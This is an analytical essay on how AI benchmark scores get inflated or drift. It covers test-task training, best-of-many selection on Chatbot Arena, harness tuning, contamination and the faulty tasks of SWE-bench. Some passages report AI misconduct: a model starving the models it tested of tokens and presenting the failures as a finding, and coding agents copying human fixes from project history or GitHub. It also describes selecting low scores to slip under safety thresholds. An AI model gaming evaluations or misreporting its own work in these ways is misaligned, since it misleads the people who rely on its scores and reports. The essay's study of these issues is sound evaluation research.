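A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on many items similar to the benchmark's, without using any of the benchmark's own. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task. Some developers mix question-and-answer exercises into the pretraining text. Others choose the pretraining text by testing which mixture leads to better benchmark scores. The three researchers regard these practices as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

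They ran 56 openly available models on MMLU and GSM8K and compared models trained before and after November 2023, around the time that developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. Models trained with more computation score higher, so the comparison had to allow for that. They fitted the equation

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r,$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computation used in pretraining, $r$ is the score from guessing, and $c_e$ marks the point at which models begin to beat guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead over older ones trained with the same amount of computation.

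Then they gave every model the same extra training and measured the lead again. The training used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K.

| Difference in accuracy, allowing for computation | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead before the practice | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Newer models' lead after the practice | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
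| Older models' gain from a single round of practice | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |

The remaining half-points are too small to distinguish from zero. The last row comes from a separate experiment, in which practice alone gave older models about as large an advantage as the newer ones had.

Memorised questions don't explain the newer models' lead on MMLU very well. The newer models had no lead on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, which normally score a model by which answer it rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's style, with all four answers listed and the model picking one. The newer models then led by about as much as on MMLU, which suggests that they were better at answering multiple-choice questions, regardless of how much they knew.

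In schools this would be coaching or reallocation, depending on what the practice teaches. MMLU is supposed to test knowledge, and practice at choosing between four answers adds no knowledge of law or virology. GSM8K is a harder case, because a model trained on 600,000 maths problems may well learn some mathematics. The experiment can't separate skill at maths from familiarity with the style of the questions, because giving every model the same training will remove an earlier lead that came from either. A customer might also prefer the model that had already practised, since she will use it without training it further.

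The comparison with schools is weakest on the resources coaching takes. Coaching a class takes lesson time, but the multiple-choice practice took only about 30 million tokens and very little computation compared with pretraining. A developer can therefore inflate a model's score on a popular benchmark without sacrificing its other abilities. The 56 models had at most 70 billion parameters and are now old, so the size of the effect could be quite different in today's leading models.

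### Choosing the best of many attempts

Benchmark scores depend partly on luck, and a developer who can try many times can choose the luckiest result. Suppose a company has $N$ equally good versions of a model, and each version's score differs from its true value by a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the best score will exceed the true value by $e_N\sigma$ on average, where $e_N$ is the expected highest of $N$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

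| Versions tested | $e_N$ | Expected inflation if $\sigma$ is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts. The same thing can happen on an ordinary benchmark of 500 items, where the standard error is about 2 points. The highest-scoring of 20 equally good versions could come out nearly 4 points too high. The inflation would usually be smaller, because the versions all answer the same items and so have some of the same chance errors.

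*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, let some companies test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Leading up to the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard, which is the number used in the last line of the table, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and university labs had none.

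To measure how much luck affects scores, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four models from other companies or labs scored between them. Arena's margin of error was about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap between identical models is unsurprising. Two versions that did differ scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

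The paper also includes simulations of the effect of many attempts. It reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, although more attempts should never produce a smaller gain. Both figures exceed those in the table above, at least partly because the simulated versions differed in quality as well as luck.

Arena's organisers disputed much of the paper. They said their policy on testing unreleased models was public and any developer could submit more models, so testing more often did not amount to unfair treatment. They also objected to the simulation, which they compared to complaining that Stephen Curry's three-point record beats the average for NBA players.

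The basketball argument is partly right. If the versions' true quality also varies, with standard deviation $\tau$, the best of $N$ scores will exceed the average version's by about $e_N\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$, and a share $\sigma^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of that lead is luck. If $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 10 points, the winner among 27 versions will score about 28 points above the average but will really be only about 14 points better. Luck affects a new model's score much more than Curry's record, which covers thousands of shots, unless Arena collects fresh votes after the company has chosen a version.

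Even the real half of the advantage may be narrow, because the company has selected for whatever pleases Arena's voters. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place. When Arena tested the version Meta had released, it ranked around 32nd.

Private versions also give their owner an advantage by collecting users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with publicly available weights had received 29.7% between them. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, which draws its questions from Arena, was 49.9%, compared with 23.5% when the mixture had none. This is training on the test task, and the best evidence that it inflated the score is that the model hardly improved on other tasks.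 However, a language model judges ArenaHard, so the effect on human votes may differ.

Most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this. The identical-copies experiment is convincing regardless of who ran it.

A pupil who retakes the SAT and sends colleges her best score also benefits from selection. But she sits the test a few times over a year or two, and colleges know that applicants do this. Schools sometimes choose who takes a test, as when Chicago moved more pupils into special education, but they can't test many versions of the same pupil, as a developer can with a model.

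### Tuning the harness

A model takes a benchmark through software called a harness, which gives it instructions, lets it use tools, limits how long it can work and extracts its answer. Changing the harness can change a model's score even if the model stays the same.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes tests of AI agents in which another language model plays the customer. In one experiment with shopping tasks, agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. A developer who tries several settings and reports the highest score benefits from luck, as on Arena, and from any quirks of those settings that suit its model.

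Scoring rules can also reward inaction. Caban reports that agents that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline booking tasks. Doing nothing can be the right response when a customer asks for something the rules forbid, but it doesn't show that an agent can handle bookings. A developer could raise a poor agent's score on such a test by making it less likely to act. Anyone who assumed that a useless agent would score zero would also misread the test's scores.

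The school counterpart is exam conditions, such as the time limit and whether pupils may use calculators. Testing companies set these in advance and approve exceptions, for example for pupils with disabilities. A Chicago teacher who quietly allowed extra time was cheating. AI developers often set their own conditions, and the results table for a new model may compare scores from one company's carefully tuned harness with scores from a rival's default one. For instance, OpenAI's most striking result on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 came from a setup adapted to its own models.

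Some tuning makes a score more accurate. If a model answers correctly but loses marks for punctuation, better instructions remove an error unrelated to ability. If the developer sells the same harness with the model, customers also get the benefit. A score is misleading when a developer obtains it with a special harness and uses it to advertise a product that customers will run without that harness.

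### Fresh copies of ImageNet and GSM8K

The obvious way to check whether models have memorised benchmark items is to write new items to the same specification and test the models again. Familiarity with the benchmark's style and memory of particular items can both raise a model's score above what its command of the domain would earn. New items remove only the gain from memory, so the drop in score measures memorisation, as long as the new set is exactly as hard as the original.

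In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues made the best-known copies by collecting new photographs for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10. Because researchers had been competing on the old images for years, the drop looked like overfitting, meaning that they had fitted their methods to those particular images.

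The models with the best scores on the old ImageNet test generally lost the least accuracy on the new one, which is evidence against overfitting. Overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, because they came after the longest period of competition. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

Most of the drop apparently came from a flaw in the copy. Recht and colleagues had matched the images on how often people agreed with the label, but they estimated this from a small number of people per image, and errors in the estimates let in harder photographs. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, which left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. Even a careful team can therefore produce a copy that is noticeably harder than the original and mistake the difference for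 inflation.

In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did find signs of memorisation. They had people write about 1,200 new grade-school maths problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models, and matched them to GSM8K in difficulty. The largest drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 percentage points in the final version of the paper and 13 in an earlier draft. Some families of models did worse on the new problems at nearly every size, while the leading models of the day lost little or nothing. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's problems word for word also tended to have larger drops, as one would expect from memorisation. But even the models with large drops could solve many of the new problems, and strong models generally still outscored weak ones.

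Annual contests now provide new versions of a test without anyone having to commission them. In 2025 Mislav Balunović and colleagues compared models on recent mathematics contests and found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, whose problems were already online when developers trained many of the models.

In 2026, a video game sequel provided a less exact copy. Epoch AI, the non-profit research group behind FrontierMath, had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy game that people have discussed online for nearly a decade. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty. To see whether this depended on old strategy guides, the researchers also tried the newly released sequel. At the hardest setting, Astra won 17% of runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, with top human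 players winning about 95% of runs, against 85% in the original. That difference looks too small to explain why Astra's rate doubled, so memory of the old game probably wasn't responsible for most of its success.

A fresh copy of a test can't detect narrow preparation, because whatever makes the old items predictable makes the new ones predictable too. In 1991, pupils did almost as well on a parallel form as on the official test, but much worse on the same content in other formats. The newer models' advantage on MMLU would probably have survived a fresh copy too, because if they were ahead from practising multiple choice, they would have been just as far ahead on new multiple-choice questions.

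Giving all the models the same practice, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, exposes this kind of preparation. But the tester has to train each model further, which outsiders usually can't do properly with a company's closed model. The alternative is to test the model on something that doesn't look like the benchmark.

### Tests on real work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own employees' work. The tasks covered five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help. Staff marked the results against the standard they would apply to a colleague.

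Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. This is less impressive than it sounds, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), because every task would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it, and the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

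Epoch repeated the comparison in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch's benchmark index with roughly equal scores, but Fable was 17 points ahead on Epoch's own work, where Astra averaged 65%. The models also tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and prefer their own output to better work by people.

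A 17-point gap between two models that tie on an index is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from only a few tasks. Suppose there were again 11 tasks, and a model's score typically varied by 20 points from one task to another. If the two models' results varied independently, the standard error of the gap would be about 8.5 points. Fable is probably better at this kind of work, but its true lead could easily be 8 points or 25.

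The gap also doesn't prove that Astra's benchmark scores are inflated. It compares two models at one time, whereas a school audit compares gains. Fable might be stronger at the things Epoch does, and an index can hide such differences even if all its benchmarks are sound. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put the earlier GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but behind it by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

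A different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first in another broad test of professional work, despite doing badly at software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, such as chip design, law and biology, obtained from 14 specialist suppliers. A buyer who wants to know which model is better at real work therefore has to specify the kind of work.

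The Remote Labor Index gives a better view of progress over time. It consists of freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work and count it as a success only if it is at least as good. Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. These rates were far below the scores in a typical launch table, but they rose quickly, so some of the improvement was real, as it was in Chicago.

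Newer models do not always score higher on this index. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored only 1.25%, behind much older systems.

### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, who worked on the study of test-task training, thinks people have misread benchmarks, which can rank models correctly even if every score is wrong. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts nearly all the familiar complaints and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks correct rankings explain why models really did improve, even though researchers put their test sets on the internet and competed over them for years, against statisticians' advice.

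Evidence from image benchmarks supports him. Besides the 2019 copies, Hardt cites ImageNot, a dataset that researchers designed to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. When they trained the important models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy, by contrast, often changes a lot even between similar datasets.

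Simple arithmetic shows when this should work. Let models A and B have true abilities $a_A$ and $a_B$, and let inflation add $h_A$ and $h_B$ to their scores. If A is the better model, it will stay ahead as long as

$$a_A-a_B>h_B-h_A.$$

Inflation that models share cancels out when they are compared. ImageNet's competitors trained on the same images and took the same test, so their inflation was probably similar. Language models train on different and mostly secret data, which makes equal inflation much less likely. If model A is truly 3 points better than model B, but practice with the test's format has raised B's score alone by 7 points, B will lead by 4.

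Hardt says rankings are less trustworthy for language models, partly because of unequal preparation. Another reason he gives is that people now combine many benchmarks into one ranking, which has some of the problems of an election. Suppose an index averages each model's rank on three tests. Model A beats B on two of them and B beats A on the third, so A leads. If two weak models are added that rank between B and A on the third test and below both on the others, A's ranks go from 1, 1 and 2 to 1, 1 and 4, while B's stay at 2, 2 and 1. B then takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed.

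His remedy for unequal preparation is to give every model the same practice before comparing them, which restores the conditions of the ImageNet contest. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says he believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. His argument seems right for its original purpose of helping researchers decide which of several methods works better. But testing models after equal practice measures their potential, and many users of benchmark scores need to know what a finished product can do now.

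### When the level matters

A buyer choosing between two similarly priced AI models mostly needs to know which ranks higher on tasks like hers. If one model costs twice as much, she also needs to know how large its lead is. If she is deciding whether to use AI at all, even a perfect ranking won't help, because the best model may still not be good enough. Epoch, for example, dropped a chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step. People continued to do the other tasks, regardless of which model ranked first.

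Law firms have faced the same problem. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes legal research tools advertised as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources). The sellers based this claim on the tools' design, which has them look up real documents before answering. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. A firm could have correctly identified the most reliable tool and still submitted false citations to a judge.

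Reynolds's main argument is that several sound studies may still not support the conclusion a buyer wants. One might show that a model answers legal questions well from supplied documents, and another that lawyers catch most errors in drafts by junior staff. Even together, these don't show how many errors will reach clients when lawyers check the work of a product built on that model. The product searches for its own documents, and its mistakes may be harder to spot than those of junior staff, so the firm has to measure directly how many errors reach clients.

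Forecasters need to know how scores change over time. If every score is 5 points too high, the trend is still correct, just as constant low student effort leaves the trend on NAEP unaffected. But growing inflation looks like progress. If the best score on a benchmark rises by 20 points in a year while inflation rises from 2 points to 8, then 6 of the 20 points, or 30% of the apparent progress, are false. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar effect. After equal practice, newer families of models were only modestly better than the best older ones for the amount of computation used, so the raw scores had exaggerated how fast developers were learning to use computation well.

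Giving models equal practice also changed when abilities seemed to appear. On benchmarks such as MMLU, small models score no better than guessing, and scores seem to rise sharply once models reach a certain size. With practice, much smaller models began to beat guessing, and their scores predicted those of larger models. The benchmark format had hidden this gradual growth, so a forecaster who relied on the raw scores could have expected a sudden jump.

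For safety thresholds, the score itself matters more than the ranking. Once a model can carry out a dangerous task, it doesn't matter whether it is the best or the fifth best at it. The danger here is usually a score that is too low, which can arise in the same ways as an inflated one. A weak harness can hide an ability that a determined user would bring out. A developer can also select the lowest score instead of the highest. Suppose the threshold is 50%, ten equally capable versions of a model have a true score of 51%, and the standard error is 2 points. The lowest of the ten results will be about 48% on average, so a developer that submitted only that version would probably pass.

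Caban proposes that when scores decide whether a system may be deployed, agreement between graders should be at least 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for exploratory work. That would reduce some of the noise near a threshold, but it wouldn't correct a bad test. Graders could agree perfectly about the airline tasks and still pass an agent that had done nothing.

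## How a test with the same name comes to measure something else

A score can also mislead because of construct drift, a change over time in what a test measures while its name and scale stay the same. Drift happens when the test's owner revises the test. It also happens when the questions stay the same but the people or models taking the test change, so that questions that once took thought become routine. And it happens when scores approach the maximum, because the few questions the best test takers still miss are often faulty.

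### Three revisions of the SAT

In 2001 Richard Atkinson, the president of the University of California, proposed that the university stop requiring the SAT. He described visiting a school where twelve-year-olds were practising verbal analogies for the test. California was one of the College Board's most important customers, and in 2005 the Board dropped the analogies. It also extended the maths to second-year algebra and added a writing section with a short essay, which raised the maximum score from 1600 to 2400.

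The Board revised the test again in 2016. It merged grammar and reading into one score, made the essay optional, stopped deducting marks for wrong answers and returned the maximum score to 1600. The digital version that American pupils have taken since 2024 lasts a little over two hours instead of three. Its reading passages have at most 150 words and one question each, while the old ones had several hundred words and about ten questions. Pupils can now use a calculator for all of the maths, which they couldn't do in one section of the 2016 test.

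Each section is still scored from 200 to 800, so a 650 from 2004 looks the same as a 650 from 2024. Suppose a pupil would score 600 on reading alone and 700 on grammar alone. She would score about 600 on the 2004 verbal section, which had no grammar questions, and about 650 on a section that gave the two skills equal weight. When the mix of skills changes, the Board can adjust the scale to keep the average pupil's score the same, but it can't do this for every pupil. A college also learns less from short passages about whether an applicant can follow a long argument, whatever her score.

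AI benchmarks also change under the same name. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch's February 2026 upgrade to its harness and token limits for that coding benchmark raised scores significantly. Epoch gave the new set-up a version number and retested key models, so its chart compares scores from the same set-up. Developers' announcements are less consistent. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. The missing tasks probably affect scores much less than the harness does. Leaving out the 16 tasks that Epoch excludes would change GPT-5 Mini's score on one leaderboard by only 0.1 points.

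### The same questions, different takers

Test makers call a change in how hard one item is, compared with the rest of the test, item parameter drift. In the simplest model from item response theory, the chance that a pupil of ability $\theta$ gets an item of difficulty $b$ right is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

Suppose a test item with a difficulty of 1 requires pupils to read an unfamiliar kind of chart. A pupil of ability 0 has a 27% chance of getting it right. If schools then start teaching that kind of chart and the item's difficulty falls to −1, a pupil of the same ability has a 73% chance. The item now mostly measures whether pupils remember a lesson, instead of whether they can work out something new.

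Intelligence tests have drifted in this way for most of a century. In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn reported that white Americans had gained about 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978. Test publishers periodically reset the average to 100, so the gains were visible only when the same people took an old test and a new one. Anyone given an old test got an inflated score, like the districts in Cannell's survey that compared their pupils with an outdated norm group.

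Later work showed that the gains were uneven. American children got much better at saying how two things are alike, but hardly improved at arithmetic. Flynn's favourite example was a question about what dogs and rabbits have in common. He thought an American in 1900 would probably have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, whereas the answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals. Schooling has made that way of classifying things a habit, so the question is now a weaker measure of how well someone reasons. In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues tested the idea statistically on five data sets. They found that higher general ability alone could not explain the gains, because some parts of the tests had become easier than others for people of equal ability.

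AI models and the tools they use change much faster than people do. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI's 2024 announcement of that benchmark, gives two scores for GPT-4 on an easier set of similar tasks. The model solved 2.7% with an early harness that looked up relevant files for it and 28.3% with a later one that let it work as an agent. The early score depended heavily on whether the lookup found the right file, while the later one depended more on whether the model could explore a large body of code by itself.

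### Faulty questions near the top of the scale

In October 1980 the PSAT, a practice version of the SAT, asked how many faces would show after joining two particular pyramids. The answer key gave seven. Daniel Lowen, a Florida student, answered five, which is right because some of the faces line up and merge, and then proved it. The bad question made little difference to most pupils, but it decided who had the top score among those who got everything else right.

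The same thing happens to a whole benchmark as models improve. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the tasks are faulty. A model solves a share $a$ of the sound tasks and passes a share $m$ of the faulty ones, so its score is

$$S=(1-f)a+fm.$$

Suppose 16% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty. While models are weak, differences in their scores mostly reflect real ability. A model that improves from solving 30% of the sound tasks to solving 60% gains 25 points, more than the 16 it could gain by passing every faulty task. Near the top of the scale, the faulty tasks can decide the ranking. A model that solves 97% of the sound tasks and passes 10% of the faulty ones scores 83%, while one that solves 94% of the sound tasks and passes half of the faulty ones scores 87%. The weaker model leads by 4 points because of whatever helps it pass faulty tasks, such as good guesses about unstated requirements or memory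 of the answers. The most influential coding benchmark has gone through this change.

### SWE-bench and its hidden tests

A team at Princeton and the University of Chicago released SWE-bench in October 2023, with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. On GitHub, where these projects keep their code, users report a bug in a post called an issue. A developer then submits a proposed fix, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. In each SWE-bench task, a model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix.

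A patch has to pass two sets of tests, which the model doesn't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the patch solves the problem. The other checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else, so it passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, solved about 2% of the tasks.

SWE-bench is cheap to run because tests grade the answers automatically, but developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, not every possible fix. In one case, a user reported that a text-processing tool ignored a setting called `copy`. The hidden test required the tool to print a warning about that setting, in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

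To remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench, OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 of them (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three people reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any reviewer found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of the rest. GPT-4o's best score on the new set was 33.2%, compared with 16% on the original.

This could have happened simply because the new set was easier. OpenAI checked by grouping tasks by how long a developer would need, and found that scores rose within the groups, as expected if the filter had removed impossible tasks. But the filter also narrowed the benchmark. About 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer over an hour, compared with fewer than 10% in SWE-bench Verified.

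Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025) found that 87% of the benchmark's tasks were bug fixes and that nearly half came from one project, the web framework Django. Half of the issues dated from 2020 or earlier. The paper concluded that the benchmark tested whether a model could make small, clearly described repairs to well-known Python code. That skill is useful but much narrower than software engineering, which companies usually said the score measured.

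### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out why progress had slowed. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

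In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make a tool that draws diagrams of code take account of type labels. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that used another name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One maths task described a single bug, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

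If a model solved every task except those 82, it would score

$$\frac{500-82}{500}=83.6\%.$$

The best model was therefore within three points of the score that a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge might expect. This ceiling is approximate because some of the faulty tasks may be solvable. OpenAI called them extremely difficult or impossible, and a model familiar with a project's naming habits might guess the name `get_annotation`. The 362 tasks outside the audit probably don't lower the ceiling much, since o3 could solve them regularly.

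Models could also get past the ceiling by relying on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from around Django 4.1. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the field had gained in the previous six months.

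OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three other models over 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a fragment of its description, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the text of one fix from little more than the task's ID. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked some of them, but OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The experiment shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

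Other estimates of the faults were lower. Brand and Denain had put the share of bad tasks at 5% to 10%, against at least 16.4% in OpenAI's audit. They extrapolated from 40 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, 14 of which they found invalid. METR asked maintainers of three of the projects to review patches that the tests had rejected, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only 1 of 27 issues.

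METR's result conflicts with the audit less than it seems to. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether particular rejected patches were correct. A weak model can fail a task with faulty tests because its own patch is wrong. METR also didn't restrict its sample to hard tasks, and it used models from 2024 and 2025, which failed more of the sound tasks than current models do. Now that models have fewer genuine failures, faulty tests account for a larger share of the failures that remain.

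### Scores above the ceiling

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the model's system card. That is about 469 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI's engineers rejected 82 of the tasks, which leaves 418, so Mythos must have passed at least 51 of the rejected ones.

To check whether memory could explain the improvement, Anthropic had a Claude model estimate the probability that each patch came from memory, according to *SWE-bench*, a companion page to that summary. The model looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. The gains held up even when Anthropic used strict thresholds to exclude patches. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence about the faulty tasks, where remembering one name can be enough to pass. Every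 patch that passes the `edit_only` test has to contain `edit_only`, so its presence doesn't show whether the model remembered the name or guessed it.

Forecasters need to know what a benchmark's scores measure. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* had a method for converting SWE-bench Verified scores into the length of task that a model completes half the time. Using this method, the commenter estimated that length at 6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 80.8%, and 34 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9%. The commenter had never published the method because the benchmark seemed to have a ceiling well below 100%, and unless one knew where the ceiling was, the results "could really be anything."

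Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing its models' scores on only the 418 other tasks, but it would need to know which ones they are. In 2024 OpenAI released its reviewers' labels for every task they checked. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI released no such labels with its 2026 audits, so other people can't check its judgements or remove the bad tasks.

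### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI had released it in September 2025, with longer tasks and more programming languages. According to the software company Tessl, it has 1,865 tasks, divided into public, held-out and commercial sets. Developers usually report scores on the public set, which has 731 tasks. OpenAI found some signs of memorization there too, but they were rarer, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

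The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the rise came from better models, but the harness also had a large effect. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 with a plain command line and with Codex, OpenAI's own coding software. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports these scores:

| Model | Plain command line | Codex | OpenAI's reported score |
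|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

The largest model led the smallest by 13 points with the plain command line but by less than 3 with Codex, so the benchmark partly measured how well a model could manage with unfamiliar tools.

CAIS found that some agents could look up the human solution in the project's stored history or on GitHub instead of fixing the bug themselves. The task then tested searching rather than programming, although its wording hadn't changed. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub, but warned that stronger models might find other ways around these restrictions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* says that Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its rankings after catching models copying solutions this way.

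In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation based on an audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher examined the flagged tasks and judged 200 to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and they judged 249 to be broken.

Either figure could be too high or too low. The engineers saw only tasks the filter had already flagged, which may have made them more suspicious, although OpenAI told them to form a view before reading the filter's analysis. On the other hand, nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny. The following table applies the earlier ceiling calculation to both benchmarks.

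| Benchmark and reviewers | Faulty tasks | Score for passing all other tasks | Top score | Fewest faulty tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, at withdrawal | 82 of 500 | 83.6% | 80.9% | 0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, April 2026 | 82 of 500 | 83.6% | 93.9% | 51 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, agents and a researcher | 200 of 731 | 72.6% | 80.3% | 56 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, engineers | 249 of 731 | 65.9% | 80.3% | 105 |

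In the last row, a score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. The engineers criticized all but 482 of the tasks, so at least 105 of those passes were on tasks they judged broken.

Many of the broken tasks were too easy to pass, so the model's passes on them don't prove that it had memorised answers. The engineers named weak tests, which let incomplete fixes through, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. A model could pass all of those with honest but incomplete fixes. Even if it did, at least 36 of its passes would be on tasks with a different main fault, such as overly strict tests or missing instructions. Some of those tasks may also have had weak tests, since the engineers often found several faults in one task. For the rest, a model could have guessed what the tests required, copied the fix from the project's history or remembered it.

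Memorisation probably contributed to the scores. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it marked the model's SWE-Bench Pro score with an asterisk about evidence of memorisation, and that Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. But nobody can tell from a total score how much memorisation contributed. Weak tests also raise scores while overly strict tests lower them, so nobody can correct a score of 80.3% by subtracting a fixed amount.

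### Whether maintainers would merge the code

Even with perfect tests, SWE-bench would leave out much of what makes a patch good. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They said whether they would merge each patch and, if not, why.

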